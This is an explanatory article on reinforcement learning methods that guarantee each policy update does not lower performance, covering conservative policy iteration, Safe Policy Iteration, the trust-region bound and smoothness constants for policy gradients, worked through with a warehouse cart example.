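# Safe learning with guaranteed improvement: why the guarantees restrict which policies can be used

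## What does it mean to guarantee that learning makes a policy better?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Most methods change the policy many times and aim for a good one at the end, without guaranteeing how well the ones in between perform. A smaller group of methods guarantees that, with high probability, each new policy performs at least as well as the one before it, or as some trusted policy already in use. These guarantees hold only under certain conditions, many of which limit the policies the method may use.

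### The basic terms

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule for the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

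J(π) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

In this example, a warehouse cart is either running or stalled. A running cart can drive slowly, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps it running, or drive fast, which earns a reward of 2 but stalls it half the time. A stalled cart can only reset, which has a reward of −2 and gets it running again. The cart starts out running, and γ is 0.9.

The policy "always slow" earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so its performance is 10. The value V(s) of a state is what the policy earns from that state onward, which is 10 for a running cart and −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 for a stalled one. If a running cart drives fast once and then goes back to driving slowly, it earns Q = 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 7) = 9.65. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which here is 9.65 − 10 = −0.35. Driving fast once is a small mistake, but a policy that always drives fast repeats it,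 and its performance is only 7.59.

A learning method searches a policy class, the set of policies it may choose from. For the cart, let the class contain every policy that drives fast with some fixed probability p. Performance is (1 + 0.1p) / (0.1 + 0.045p), which falls steadily as p rises.

Many guarantees also need a measure of how far apart two policies are in a given state. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. KL divergence is the average, under one policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

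KL(π‖π′) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) )

If the old policy drives fast with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.2, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence of the old policy from the new is 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. The two measures differ most when a policy is almost certain to take, or not to take, an action. If the old policy never drives fast and the new one does so with probability 0.1, the total variation distance is again 0.1, but the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is infinite, because the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes. Data from the old policy therefore contain no information about how that action turns out.

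### Policy oscillation

Suppose the cart starts with "always slow" and tries driving fast ten times to learn how often it stalls. The probability that it stalls three times or fewer is about 17%. With three stalls in ten, the estimate for driving fast is 10.19, when the true value is 9.65, and a learner that takes the action with the highest estimate switches to driving fast. Performance drops from 10 to 7.59. After more stalls, the learner estimates the rate accurately and switches back. The final policy is fine, but the warehouse performs worse until then.

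This is usually called policy oscillation, a term with two senses. The narrow sense comes from policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates the current policy and then switches to the greedy policy, the one that takes the best action in every state according to that evaluation. If the evaluation is exact, the policies never get worse and reach an optimal one in a finite number of rounds. With approximate evaluation, neither is certain, and Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, warned that the process may cycle between poor policies. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) uses the term in a broader sense, which is the one that matters for guarantees, to mean any case where an updated policy performs worse.

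Wagner, in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, gives probably the smallest example of a cycle. An agent chooses left or right twice in a row and cannot tell the two situations apart. Only left followed by right earns a reward. An agent that always goes left finds, through occasional random trials, that going right is better at the second decision, so it switches to always going right. It then finds that going left is better at the first decision, so it switches back. Neither policy ever earns the reward, while an agent that tosses a fair coin at each decision earns it a quarter of the time. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, accordingly identify the sudden jump to the greedy policy as the key source of oscillation, and favour smaller moves among random policies.

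It is less clear how much harm these cycles do in practice. The usual example was Tetris, where scores under approximate policy iteration rose fast and then fell badly, but Wagner's experiments suggest that numerical instability was the main cause. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that a policy can converge reliably and still be arbitrarily far from optimal, so convergence is not a sign of success either.

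The problem is common in the broader sense. *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021) describes a training run in which the reward dropped abruptly after good progress and then recovered. On a harder version of the task, the reward rose and fell for up to 60 million steps, and training did not produce a solution until 100 million steps. Each peak spanned many updates, so the swings were not just noise.

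A single update can make a policy much worse. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) made a separate update to the same trained policy from each of many small random batches of data, then measured the return (the total reward of a trial) of each resulting policy. For PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the standard deviation of these returns was about 106 on one simulated walking task and 799 on another, although only the batch differed.

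Language models can also get worse during training. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) document a coding agent whose reward on its training tasks fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 logged steps, and on held-out tasks from 0.230 to 0.014. By the end it had stopped using its tools and was writing shell commands into its prose. They chose this single run to demonstrate a diagnostic tool, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, calls collapse the most common way for a run to fail.

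Such drops are sometimes unnecessary for reaching a better policy. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained four algorithms on several tasks in sequence. Each did sharply worse on an earlier task after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or fully. For two of them, SAC and SAC-D, the policies on a straight line between the parameters at the start and end of a training stage kept nearly all of their performance on the earlier task, so a path without the drop existed, but training did not follow it.

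None of this matters much if learning happens in a simulator and only the final policy is deployed. But some systems have no reliable simulator, so learning has to happen, or at least finish, on the real machine or with real people, where every intermediate policy has real effects. *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2022) addresses this case and assumes that the reward already reflects any damage a policy might do.

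### Four requirements

Papini and colleagues discuss four versions of the requirement that learning not make things worse. In the table, πₖ is the policy after k updates, π_b is a trusted baseline policy, λ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the user picks, and c is a fixed number. For the last column, suppose that learning started from the cart's old controller, which always drives fast (7.59), and has now reached "always slow" (10), and that the operator has chosen λ = 0.8 and c = 5.

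| Requirement | Condition on each new policy | Lowest permissible J for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) | 10 |
| Milestone constraint | J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ λ · max{ J(π₁), …, J(πₖ) } | 8 |
| Baseline constraint | J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ λ · J(π_b) | 6.07 |
| Fixed threshold | J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ c | 5 |

Under monotonic improvement, the cart can now only drive slowly. The milestone constraint lets it drive fast up to 77% of the time, so it can experiment. The other two constraints allow any policy in the class.

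The order in the table, from strict to loose, depends on a few conditions. With λ = 1, the milestone constraint is the same as monotonic improvement. The milestone constraint implies the baseline constraint only if learning starts from the baseline and both constraints use the same λ. For example, a milestone constraint at 80% can let performance fall below a baseline that the user wants to match in full. The strictness of a fixed threshold depends on its value c, and setting c = λ · J(π_b) makes it the baseline constraint.

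Requiring a fraction of the best performance so far also causes problems when performance is negative. If the best policy so far scores −10, then 80% of that is −8, so the requirement that was meant to be looser than monotonic improvement is stricter. In a task without an end, like the cart's, one can add a large enough constant to every reward to make all performances positive. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it changes how large a loss of 20% is.

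### What "with high probability" covers

A learner can't observe J directly. It sees only a finite number of trials, and an unlucky batch can mislead any method, as the ten fast drives misled the cart. So the guarantees come with a failure probability δ, which is the maximum probability, over the randomness in the data, that the requirement is violated. Because J is an average, a cart may still stall on any given day even when its guarantee holds.

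If δ limits the chance of failure for each update rather than for the whole of learning, the guarantee becomes very weak over many updates. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of lowering performance, independently of the others. Over 100 updates, the expected number of failures is five, and the chance of having none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The remedy is to divide the total allowed failure probability δ among the updates. The chance that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent (the union bound). If the number of updates K is known in advance, each can have δ/K. If it is not, Papini and colleagues give update k a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)). With δ = 5%, this is 2.5% for the first update, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the intermediate terms cancel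 in the sum, and the total after K updates is δ(1 − 1/(K+1)). After 100 updates the total is 4.95%, and it stays below 5% however long learning goes on.

Later updates thus have to be far more certain than early ones. The hundredth may fail with a probability of only about five in a million. The data needed grows slowly with the number of updates. Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, analyse a method that accepts an update only if the new policy does at least as well as the old one in test trials. To estimate performance to within ε at each of T updates, their method needs a number of trials per policy proportional to ln(2T/δ)/ε². At δ = 5%, covering 100 updates instead of one takes 2.25 times as many trials per policy, and covering 10,000 takes 3.5 times as many. The number of trials grows much faster with precision, quadrupling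 when ε is halved. Improvement is also "monotonic" only in a limited sense, because each accepted update may still lower performance by up to 2ε, and these losses can add up over many updates.

### Restrictions on the class and on the step

Restricting the class limits which policies a method can reach. Suppose a proof requires some randomness, so the cart's class shrinks to policies that drive fast between 5% and 95% of the time. The method then cannot reach "always slow", which has a performance of 10. The best remaining policy has a performance of 9.83, and more data cannot close the gap.

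A restriction on the step limits how far one update can move the policy. If p could change by at most 0.1 per update, then after its ten misleading trials the cart would drive fast 10% of the time, and performance would fall to 9.67 instead of 7.59. But the limit slows good changes just as much, so a cart that always drives fast at first would need ten updates to reach "always slow". According to Metelli and colleagues, the more trustworthy the estimate of an action's value, the further a method can safely move from the current policy.

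A limit on distance can be either kind of restriction, depending on which policy the distance is measured from. A cart that must stay within 0.1 of its previous policy can still reach any policy in the class through repeated updates. But if it must stay within 0.1 of its original policy, and that policy was "always fast", it will always drive fast at least 90% of the time, and its performance can never exceed 7.76. A step limit can also stop learning. In the analysis by Papini and colleagues, when the batch of data is too small relative to the estimated gradient, the largest improvement they can guarantee is zero, and so is the corresponding step size.

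## How can a new policy be shown to be better before it is run?

A method that guarantees improvement has to estimate a new policy's performance from data collected by running the old one, because running the new policy, though the surest test, could do damage before its performance is known. The methods in this section build on an equation that Kakade and Langford (2002) used in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to compare the performance of two policies.

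### The performance difference identity

Let π be the old policy, with value V and advantage A, and let π′ be the new one. Suppose π′ runs from a starting state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on. Each action it takes has an advantage under the old policy. On average, this advantage is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. The discounted sum of these advantages is

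[r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[r₃ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)] + …

The term γV(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later value. Only the discounted rewards and −V(s₀) remain. The rewards average J(π′) and V(s₀) averages J(π), so the sum is the difference in performance. Grouped by state, it reads

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ d′(s) Ā(s)

Here d′(s) is the share of discounted time the new policy spends in state s, and Ā(s) is the average advantage of the actions it takes there.

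For example, if the warehouse cart switches from "always slow" to "always fast", Ā is −0.35 when the cart is running and 0 when it is stalled, because a stalled cart has only one action. "Always fast" spends 69% of its discounted time running. The difference is −0.35 × 0.69 / 0.1, or −2.41, which is the drop from 10 to 7.59.

If Ā(s) is zero or more in every state, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one, whichever states it visits. This is why policy iteration with exact values never lowers performance. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that when values are estimated, Ā will usually be negative in some states. Whether the new policy is better then depends partly on how often it visits those states, and the old data do not contain that information.

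The usual remedy is to put the old policy's time shares d(s) in place of the new ones. The result is a surrogate objective:

estimated gain = M/(1−γ), where M = Σ d(s) Ā(s)

Kakade and Langford call M the policy advantage. For the cart, the estimated gain is −3.5, while the true change is −2.41. They differ because the estimate uses only the states visited by the old policy, "always slow", which spends all its time running. This estimate is too low, which is safe, but an estimate can also be too high. Suppose the new policy also restarts a stalled cart in a way that reduces the reward by 12 instead of 2. The true change is then −33.4, but the estimate is still −3.5 because the old policy never stalls.

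The estimate is accurate for very small changes of policy, so a small enough step that raises it also raises J. To find out how small, one needs a limit on the error. Every bound in this section has the same form:

true gain ≥ estimated gain − penalty for the distance between the policies

When the new policy is close to the old one, the estimated gain shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, and the penalty shrinks in proportion to the square of that distance. So if any estimated gain is possible, some step is small enough to be safe.

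### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted to avoid the sudden jump to the greedy policy. If the estimated values are wrong by up to e, that jump can lower performance by as much as 2γe/(1−γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 19.8. Their method, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way:

1. Find a target policy that mostly takes actions with high advantages. It may be worse than the current policy in some states.
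2. Estimate the target's policy advantage M from trials of the current policy.
3. Stop if M is too small to tell apart from estimation error.
4. Otherwise, mix the two policies, new policy = (1−α) · current + α · target, and go back to step 1.

The mixture makes a fresh random choice at every step, and follows the target with probability α. Until it first does so, it visits states exactly as the current policy would, so the surrogate is accurate. By step t, it has followed the target at least once with probability 1 − (1−α)ᵗ. After that, the states may be ones where the target does badly. If B is the largest size of the target's Ā(s) in any state, the average advantage can then differ from the estimate by at most 2B. Summing over all steps gives

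J(new) − J(current) ≥ α/(1−γ) · ( M − 2αγB / (1 − γ(1−α)) )

The penalty contains α twice because harm requires the policy to follow the target twice, first at an earlier step, which may lead it to an unfamiliar state, and then again in that state. Kakade and Langford report that a two-state example attains this bound for every α.

B is unknown, so the method uses the worst value possible when rewards lie between 0 and R. The best mixing weight is then α = (1−γ)²M/(4R), which guarantees a gain of (1−γ)M²/(8R).

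These steps are tiny. Suppose the cart starts with "always fast" and the target is "always slow", and add 2 to every reward so that all rewards lie between 0 and 4. M is about 0.17, so α is about 0.0001, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00009 out of a possible 2.41. Even with exact advantages, the cart would need nearly 8,000 updates to halve its share of fast driving. It would never reach "always slow", because each mixture keeps some of the old policy.

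The method allows for estimation error. Suppose performance runs from 0 to R and the search for a target has accuracy ε. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, every update improves performance and the method stops after at most 72R²/ε² rounds. This limit holds because each update adds at least ε²/(72R) and performance cannot exceed R. If ε is 1% of R, the limit is 720,000 rounds, each with its own batch of trials.

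Kakade and Langford guarantee improved performance on trials that start in states drawn from a distribution the learner chooses. They assume that the learner can restart the system in these states, because a policy's own data may contain almost no information about how to improve. In their example, a corridor of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. But they also say that, in general, an update cannot be guaranteed to improve performance from both the chosen and the real starting states. A learner that restarts only in the real starting states gets the guarantee that matters in use, but it may stop far from the best policy. Restarting in freely chosen states also usually requires a simulator, which the learner may not have.

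### Safe Policy Iteration

Much of the caution in conservative policy iteration comes from assuming the worst about quantities that one could measure. Pirotta and colleagues proposed Safe Policy Iteration in 2013 to use those quantities instead, and Metelli and colleagues later tightened and extended it. Their main bound is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ M/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ)² · D · W

D is the average total variation distance between the two policies over the states that the old one visits. W is the difference between the largest and smallest Ā(s). If the target matches the current policy in most states, or its advantages are small, the penalty is small and the method can take a larger step.

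For the cart, the first mixing weight is 0.056 instead of 0.0001, and each update lowers the share of fast driving by 5.6 percentage points. The weight rises as the two policies get closer, until it reaches 1 and the cart fully adopts the target policy, "always slow". This takes 18 updates. Metelli and colleagues prove that, given exact values, this version always reaches the optimal policy in a finite number of updates, as long as that policy is unique and every policy visits every state.

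They also tested several versions on a chain of 50 states, where the agent walks left or right and two states give a reward. The values were exact, so there was no error to guard against and caution only slowed learning. Ordinary policy iteration reached the optimum in one update, Safe Policy Iteration needed 44, and conservative policy iteration had still not reached it after 500.

The results change when the methods must estimate values from samples. The table gives results for a four-state chain with a discount factor of 0.5, where the best possible performance is 1.8. The last column is the average number of updates times the number of samples per update.

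| Method | Updates | Final performance | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.59 | 507 million |
| Safe Policy Iteration, one mixing weight | 16.5 | 1.60 | 32 million |
| Safe Policy Iteration, a weight for each state | 15 | 1.80 | 199 million |

Safe Policy Iteration needs far fewer samples, but it still took 32 million for a problem with only four states and two actions. With a single weight for all states, it stopped 11% short of the optimum because the remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from error. With a separate weight for each state, it reached the optimum but took six times as many samples.

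In larger problems, the sample sizes that Metelli and colleagues' theory requires were impractical. On a five-by-five grid, a full search for the target would have to compare about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. They used much smaller samples, so these runs no longer had the formal guarantee. Ordinary policy iteration kept switching between the best policy and worse ones, while the safe versions improved steadily. However, conservative policy iteration with a fixed mixing weight of 0.05, chosen by trial and error, quickly reached a policy almost as good as the best one. This suggests that much of the practical benefit comes from taking partial steps, and that the steps can often be much larger than the proofs allow. But somebody has to find the right weight, and testing weights on a real machine carries the risk that the guarantee is meant to remove.

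### The trust-region theorem

The bound of Kakade and Langford applies only to mixtures, which Schulman and colleagues call unwieldy and restrictive in practice. The bound behind Safe Policy Iteration covers any two policies, but its algorithms still produce mixtures. Schulman and colleagues dropped the mixture altogether. They proved that for any two stochastic policies,

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ M/(1−γ) − 4γA_max/(1−γ)² · D_max²

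where A_max is the largest size of any advantage and D_max is the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state.

One of their two proofs uses the same idea as the proof for mixtures. If two policies are within a distance D_max in every state, one can run them side by side and link their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − D_max at each step. The surrogate is accurate for the first disagreement, and errors can come only from later ones. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, so its size is proportional to D_max².

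The theorem leads to a procedure with guaranteed improvement. Each update chooses the policy with the highest value of the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the policy's true gain. This bound is zero for the old policy, so the chosen policy's bound, and therefore its true gain, is at least zero.

The guarantee can allow only very small updates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, the penalty is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 39,600, times the squared distance. If the policy advantage M is 0.1 times the distance, the estimated gain is 10 times the distance, which exceeds the penalty only if the distance is below 0.00025. The new policy may therefore shift at most 0.025% of its probability from some actions to others in any state. The best guaranteed gain, at half that distance, is about 0.0006.

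Some versions of the theorem, including the one in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), have a 2 in place of the 4. This halves the penalty to 19,800 and doubles the limit to about 0.0005. The 2 is correct if the best and worst actions in any state differ in value by at most 1, and Metelli and colleagues prove a bound of this size for action values between 0 and 1. But advantages between −1 and 1 allow a difference of 2, and then the proof needs the 4. The limit is tiny either way, and it shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1, because the penalty grows with 1/(1−γ)² and the gain only with 1/(1−γ). With the 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the same example allows a distance of 0.0028, about eleven times as much.

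The next table compares the bounds on the cart's first update from "always fast" towards "always slow", using exact advantages. Each row shows the step with the largest guaranteed gain.

| Bound | Probability moved to driving slowly | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration, worst-case B | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00017 |
| Trust-region theorem | 0.0096 | 0.0080 | 0.016 |
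| Safe Policy Iteration | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.094 |

A complete switch would gain 2.41 at once. Each of these bounds is true, and on this cart each guarantees about half of the step's actual gain. But none can certify the large step that would be best.

Schulman and colleagues also give a version of the bound that uses KL divergence, which can replace the squared total variation distance in the penalty because it is never smaller. The KL divergence of the old policy from the new one is infinite if the new policy completely drops an action that the old one sometimes takes. A method that maximises this version of the bound can therefore make an action very rare but can never rule it out. For example, if the cart starts out driving fast half the time, its policy can approach "always slow" but will always keep some chance of driving fast.

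Applying the theorem to a real learner raises two further problems. First, the theorem assumes exact advantages, so a guarantee from data needs an extra allowance for estimation error, as in Kakade and Langford's method. Second, D_max covers every state, including those that are not in the data. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) deals with the second problem by penalising the average distance, which can be estimated from samples. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses a bound of this kind to limit how much an update of fixed size can lower performance, which is a weaker guarantee than improvement. TRPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues actually ran, also replaces the penalty with a looser limit on the average KL divergence, because the theoretical penalty made the steps too small.

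A guarantee can also limit something other than the distance between policies. Sun (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, derives one by limiting the largest value of the advantage-weighted ratio between the new and old action probabilities. This removes the trust region, but the new policy still cannot move freely away from the old one.

### Mixtures and convex policy classes

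Mixing two policies can produce a policy outside the class they came from. A policy class is convex if every mixture of two of its policies is also in the class. The cart's class is convex, because mixing a policy that drives fast 20% of the time with one that drives fast 60% of the time gives a policy with another percentage. The class of all policies is also convex in a problem small enough to list every state in a table. The classes people use for larger problems are usually not convex.

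Suppose a cart meets an obstacle and chooses its steering angle from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the policy's parameters. One policy steers about 20 degrees left and another about 20 degrees right. An equal mixture of the two goes left half the time and right half the time, so it still avoids the obstacle. But no normal distribution has two peaks, so the mixture is outside the policy class. Averaging the two means gives a policy that is in the class but drives straight into the obstacle.

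The difficulty also arises with a few discrete actions, though it is less visible. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and takes an action with probability 1/(1+e^−θ) in one state and 1/(1+e^−2θ) in another. With θ = 0, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.50, and with θ = 2 they are 0.88 and 0.98. An equal mixture of these two policies has probabilities 0.69 and 0.74. No single θ gives both, because getting 0.69 in the first state requires a θ of about 0.8, which gives 0.83 in the second.

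A method that mixes policies from such a class can store every policy it has mixed in, along with its weight. The guarantee then holds exactly, but storage grows with each update, and with neural networks each entry is a whole network. Even at an accuracy of 10% of R, Kakade and Langford's limit allows 7,200 rounds. The method can instead fit a single policy from the class to the mixture. This keeps storage constant, but the bound doesn't cover the fitted policy, and the fitting error may reduce performance by more than the tiny gain that the bound guarantees. The trust-region theorem avoids this problem because it applies directly to any stochastic policy in the class.

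The policies that mixtures can reach also depend on the available targets. In a blackjack experiment, Metelli and colleagues gave their methods only three target policies. The methods that used one mixing weight for all states ended with a blend of the three. Those that used a separate weight for each state could follow different targets for different hands, and they found better policies faster. A single-weight method would need about 10⁷³ targets to have the same freedom.

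Convexity has a benefit too. Methods that improve a policy in small steps can usually promise only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Scherrer and Geist (2014), in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, prove that in a convex class any local optimum comes with a limit on how far it is from the best policy of all:

J(best) − J(found) ≤ K/(1−γ) · ( E/(1−γ) + ε )

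Here ε is the steepest improvement still available from mixing in another policy from the class. E measures how poorly the class can imitate greedy policies, and is zero if the class contains them all. K measures how poorly the starting states used in training cover the states that the best policy visits.

The proof relies on the policy class being convex. When a policy starts to mix in another one, performance changes at a rate of M/(1−γ), where M is the other policy's policy advantage. In a convex class, the method can move towards every other member, so at a local optimum none of them has a policy advantage above (1−γ)ε. By the performance difference identity, this limits how far performance can fall below that of the best policy. In a class that is not convex, the path towards a better policy may lead outside the class, and the method can get stuck.

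If E and ε are both zero and training starts cover every state, a local optimum is the best of all policies. But a convex class can still lack good policies. In Wagner's left-or-right example, the convex class contains one policy for each probability of going left. Its only local optimum chooses left or right with equal probability, while an agent that could tell the two decisions apart would earn the reward every time. This is consistent with the theorem because E is large in this example.

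Scherrer and Geist found no satisfactory parametric class that is convex, even for a problem with a single state, and they consider designing a useful one an open problem. They suggest searching all mixtures of policies from a simpler class instead, and show that conservative policy iteration does this. On hundreds of randomly generated problems, their version with a fixed mixing weight of 0.1 was clearly better and more consistent than approximate policy iteration. As in the experiments on the grid, the successful method used partial steps that were larger than the tiny ones that guarantee improvement at every update.

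### Restricting the value estimate instead

All the methods so far limit how the policy can change. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) instead limit the estimate of the policy's value, and let the policy jump to the greedy policy each time. They argue that inaccurate values are the root of the problem, and that the guarantees of conservative policy iteration and TRPO require accurate values for every state and action. This is fair to the trust-region theorem, which assumes exact advantages, but less fair to conservative policy iteration, which needs only an accurate average, M, for each target.

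Reliable Policy Iteration searches for an estimate f of the action values that, in every state and for every action, is no higher than the reward plus the discounted average of f at the next step under the current policy. If f meets this condition, replacing it with that sum never lowers it, and repeating the replacement leads to the true values, so f is a lower limit on what the policy earns. The greedy policy for f meets the same condition because it picks the actions with the highest f, so f is also a lower limit on what the greedy policy earns. Each new estimate must also be at least as high as the last. For the cart, one could start with f = −20 everywhere, which is what it would earn if every reward were −2.

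This method allows the policy to change by any amount and to be deterministic, but its guarantee is weaker. The lower limit on performance never falls, but performance itself can. A policy that earns 10 can be replaced by one that earns 8, as long as the limit was no higher than 8. Of the four requirements, this matches the fixed threshold, except that the threshold rises during learning, rather than monotonic improvement.

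The test also has to hold for every state and action, and checking it exactly requires knowing the probability of each possible next state. For larger problems, Eshwar and colleagues train a neural network with a penalty for violating the test, which discourages violations but cannot rule them out. In their experiments on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the estimates did stay below the true returns.

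## Why do guaranteed gradient updates need smooth, random policies?

The penalty in the trust-region theorem depends on the largest distance between two policies in any state, which a learner usually cannot measure. Papini and colleagues instead measure the distance between the policies' parameters, which the learner always knows. Their penalty contains a constant that one can calculate before learning starts from the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the form of the policy. But the constant exists only for some policy classes, in practice classes of random policies.

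### Gradient ascent and curvature

Policy gradient methods improve a policy by adjusting its parameters θ. They estimate the gradient ∇J(θ), which points in the direction where performance rises fastest, and move a little way along it:

θ_new = θ + α ∇J(θ)

α is the step size. The gradient gives the slope only at the current θ, so a large step can overshoot a peak and end up lower on the other side. The safe step size depends on how quickly the slope changes.

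Suppose the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance in θ. L is the smoothness constant. After a distance x, the slope in the direction of travel has fallen by at most Lx. Adding up this loss over the whole step gives at most L/2 times the squared distance, so

J(θ_new) − J(θ) ≥ ∇J(θ) · Δ − (L/2) ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the change in the parameters and ‖Δ‖ is its length. This is again an estimated gain minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

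The bound holds for a step in any direction. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) applies it to both the return on a task and a measure of risk. Its method picks a direction that is favourable for both, finds the largest safe step for each, and limits the step to the smaller one.

J is unknown, so the learner cannot measure L directly and needs an upper bound on L derived from known facts.

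### Smoothing policy classes

The limit comes from the score function, ψ = ∇ log π(a|s), which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters affects the probability of an action. Papini and colleagues call a policy class smoothing if three numbers ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃ exist such that, in every state and for every θ,

- the average length of the score, E‖ψ‖, is at most ξ₁
- its average squared length, E‖ψ‖², is at most ξ₂
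- the average size of its derivative, E‖∇ψ‖, is at most ξ₃

The averages are over the policy's own actions. The policies must also be twice differentiable, and the set of allowed parameters must be convex.

Suppose the warehouse cart drives fast with probability p = 1/(1+e^−θ). The score is 1 − p when the cart drives fast and −p when it drives slowly. Its average size is 2p(1−p), which is at most ½. Its average square and the size of its derivative are both p(1−p), which is at most ¼. So this policy class is smoothing, with ξ₁ = ½ and ξ₂ = ξ₃ = ¼.

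Gaussian policies can satisfy these conditions because the conditions limit averages, not the score of each action. A Gaussian policy draws its action from a normal distribution, and its score is proportional to the distance between the action and the mean. That distance can be arbitrarily large, so the score has no upper limit, but very distant actions are so rare that the averages stay finite. Earlier proofs usually assumed a limit on the policy's derivatives for every action, which Gaussian policies do not satisfy.

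### From the three conditions to L

The gradient of performance is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits, weighted by discounted time:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ψ Q(s, a) ]

An action with a high value Q thus pulls the parameters towards making it more likely. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes in each direction:

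∇²J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ (ψψᵀ + ∇ψ) Q + ψ(∇Q)ᵀ + (∇Q)ψᵀ ]

If no direction has a curvature above L, then L is a valid smoothness constant. The three conditions limit each term:

1. If no reward is larger than R in absolute size, no action value is larger than R/(1−γ). The terms with ψψᵀ and ∇ψ are therefore at most ξ₂R/(1−γ) and ξ₃R/(1−γ).
2. ∇Q measures how the value of an action changes when the policy's later behaviour changes. By the gradient formula, it is at most γξ₁R/(1−γ)².
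3. Each of the last two terms multiplies ∇Q by a score, so it is at most γξ₁²R/(1−γ)².

Adding these up and dividing by 1−γ gives

L = R/(1−γ)² · ( 2γξ₁²/(1−γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃ )

Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2021), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, found a smaller constant that is also valid:

L = R(ξ₂ + ξ₃)/(1−γ)²

Looking at whole trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in a trial) makes the first condition unnecessary. A reward at step t depends on the scores of all t actions up to then. Each score averages zero given what happened before it, so scores from different steps cancel on average. The squared length of their sum therefore grows on average with t, rather than with t² as it would if the scores all pointed the same way.

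For the cart, R is 2 and γ is 0.9, so the first formula gives L = 1,000 and the sharper one gives 100. Since the cart's performance has an exact formula, we can also calculate its true curvature, which never exceeds about 0.23. Both constants are valid, but even the smaller one is more than 400 times that maximum. The proofs have to cover action values anywhere between −20 and 20, while the cart's values for driving fast and driving slowly never differ by more than 0.35.

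### Why randomness helps

R is the only fact about the environment in either formula. Rewards and movements can therefore change abruptly from one state or action to the next, and the policy's randomness makes up for this.

Suppose a cart has to stop near the edge of a loading dock. It earns 1 if it stops before the edge and −1 if it goes over. If the cart always stops exactly at its target θ, performance jumps from 1 to −1 as θ crosses the edge, so no finite L exists. Everywhere else the slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate how close the edge is, and even a tiny step can lower performance by 2.

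If the stopping point instead varies around θ with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ, performance becomes an average over many stopping points. As θ approaches the edge, the share of stops beyond it rises gradually, so performance falls smoothly. The performance curve has a slope of at most 0.8/σ and a curvature of at most 0.48/σ². For this one-step problem, the general formula gives L = 2/σ², about four times the actual maximum curvature. More noise makes the curve gentler and allows longer gradient steps, but it also sends the cart over the edge more often.

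One could instead assume that the environment is smooth. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) lists smoothness constants for both approaches. One constant contains 1/σ² and does not require a smooth environment. The other does not depend on the noise, but it requires known limits on how quickly rewards and transitions change with the action, and its leading term grows with 1/(1−γ)³ instead of 1/(1−γ)². Such limits may be hard to establish for a real machine, and they do not exist where there is an edge like the dock's. A limit on the size of the reward is usually easy to find, because people design the reward.

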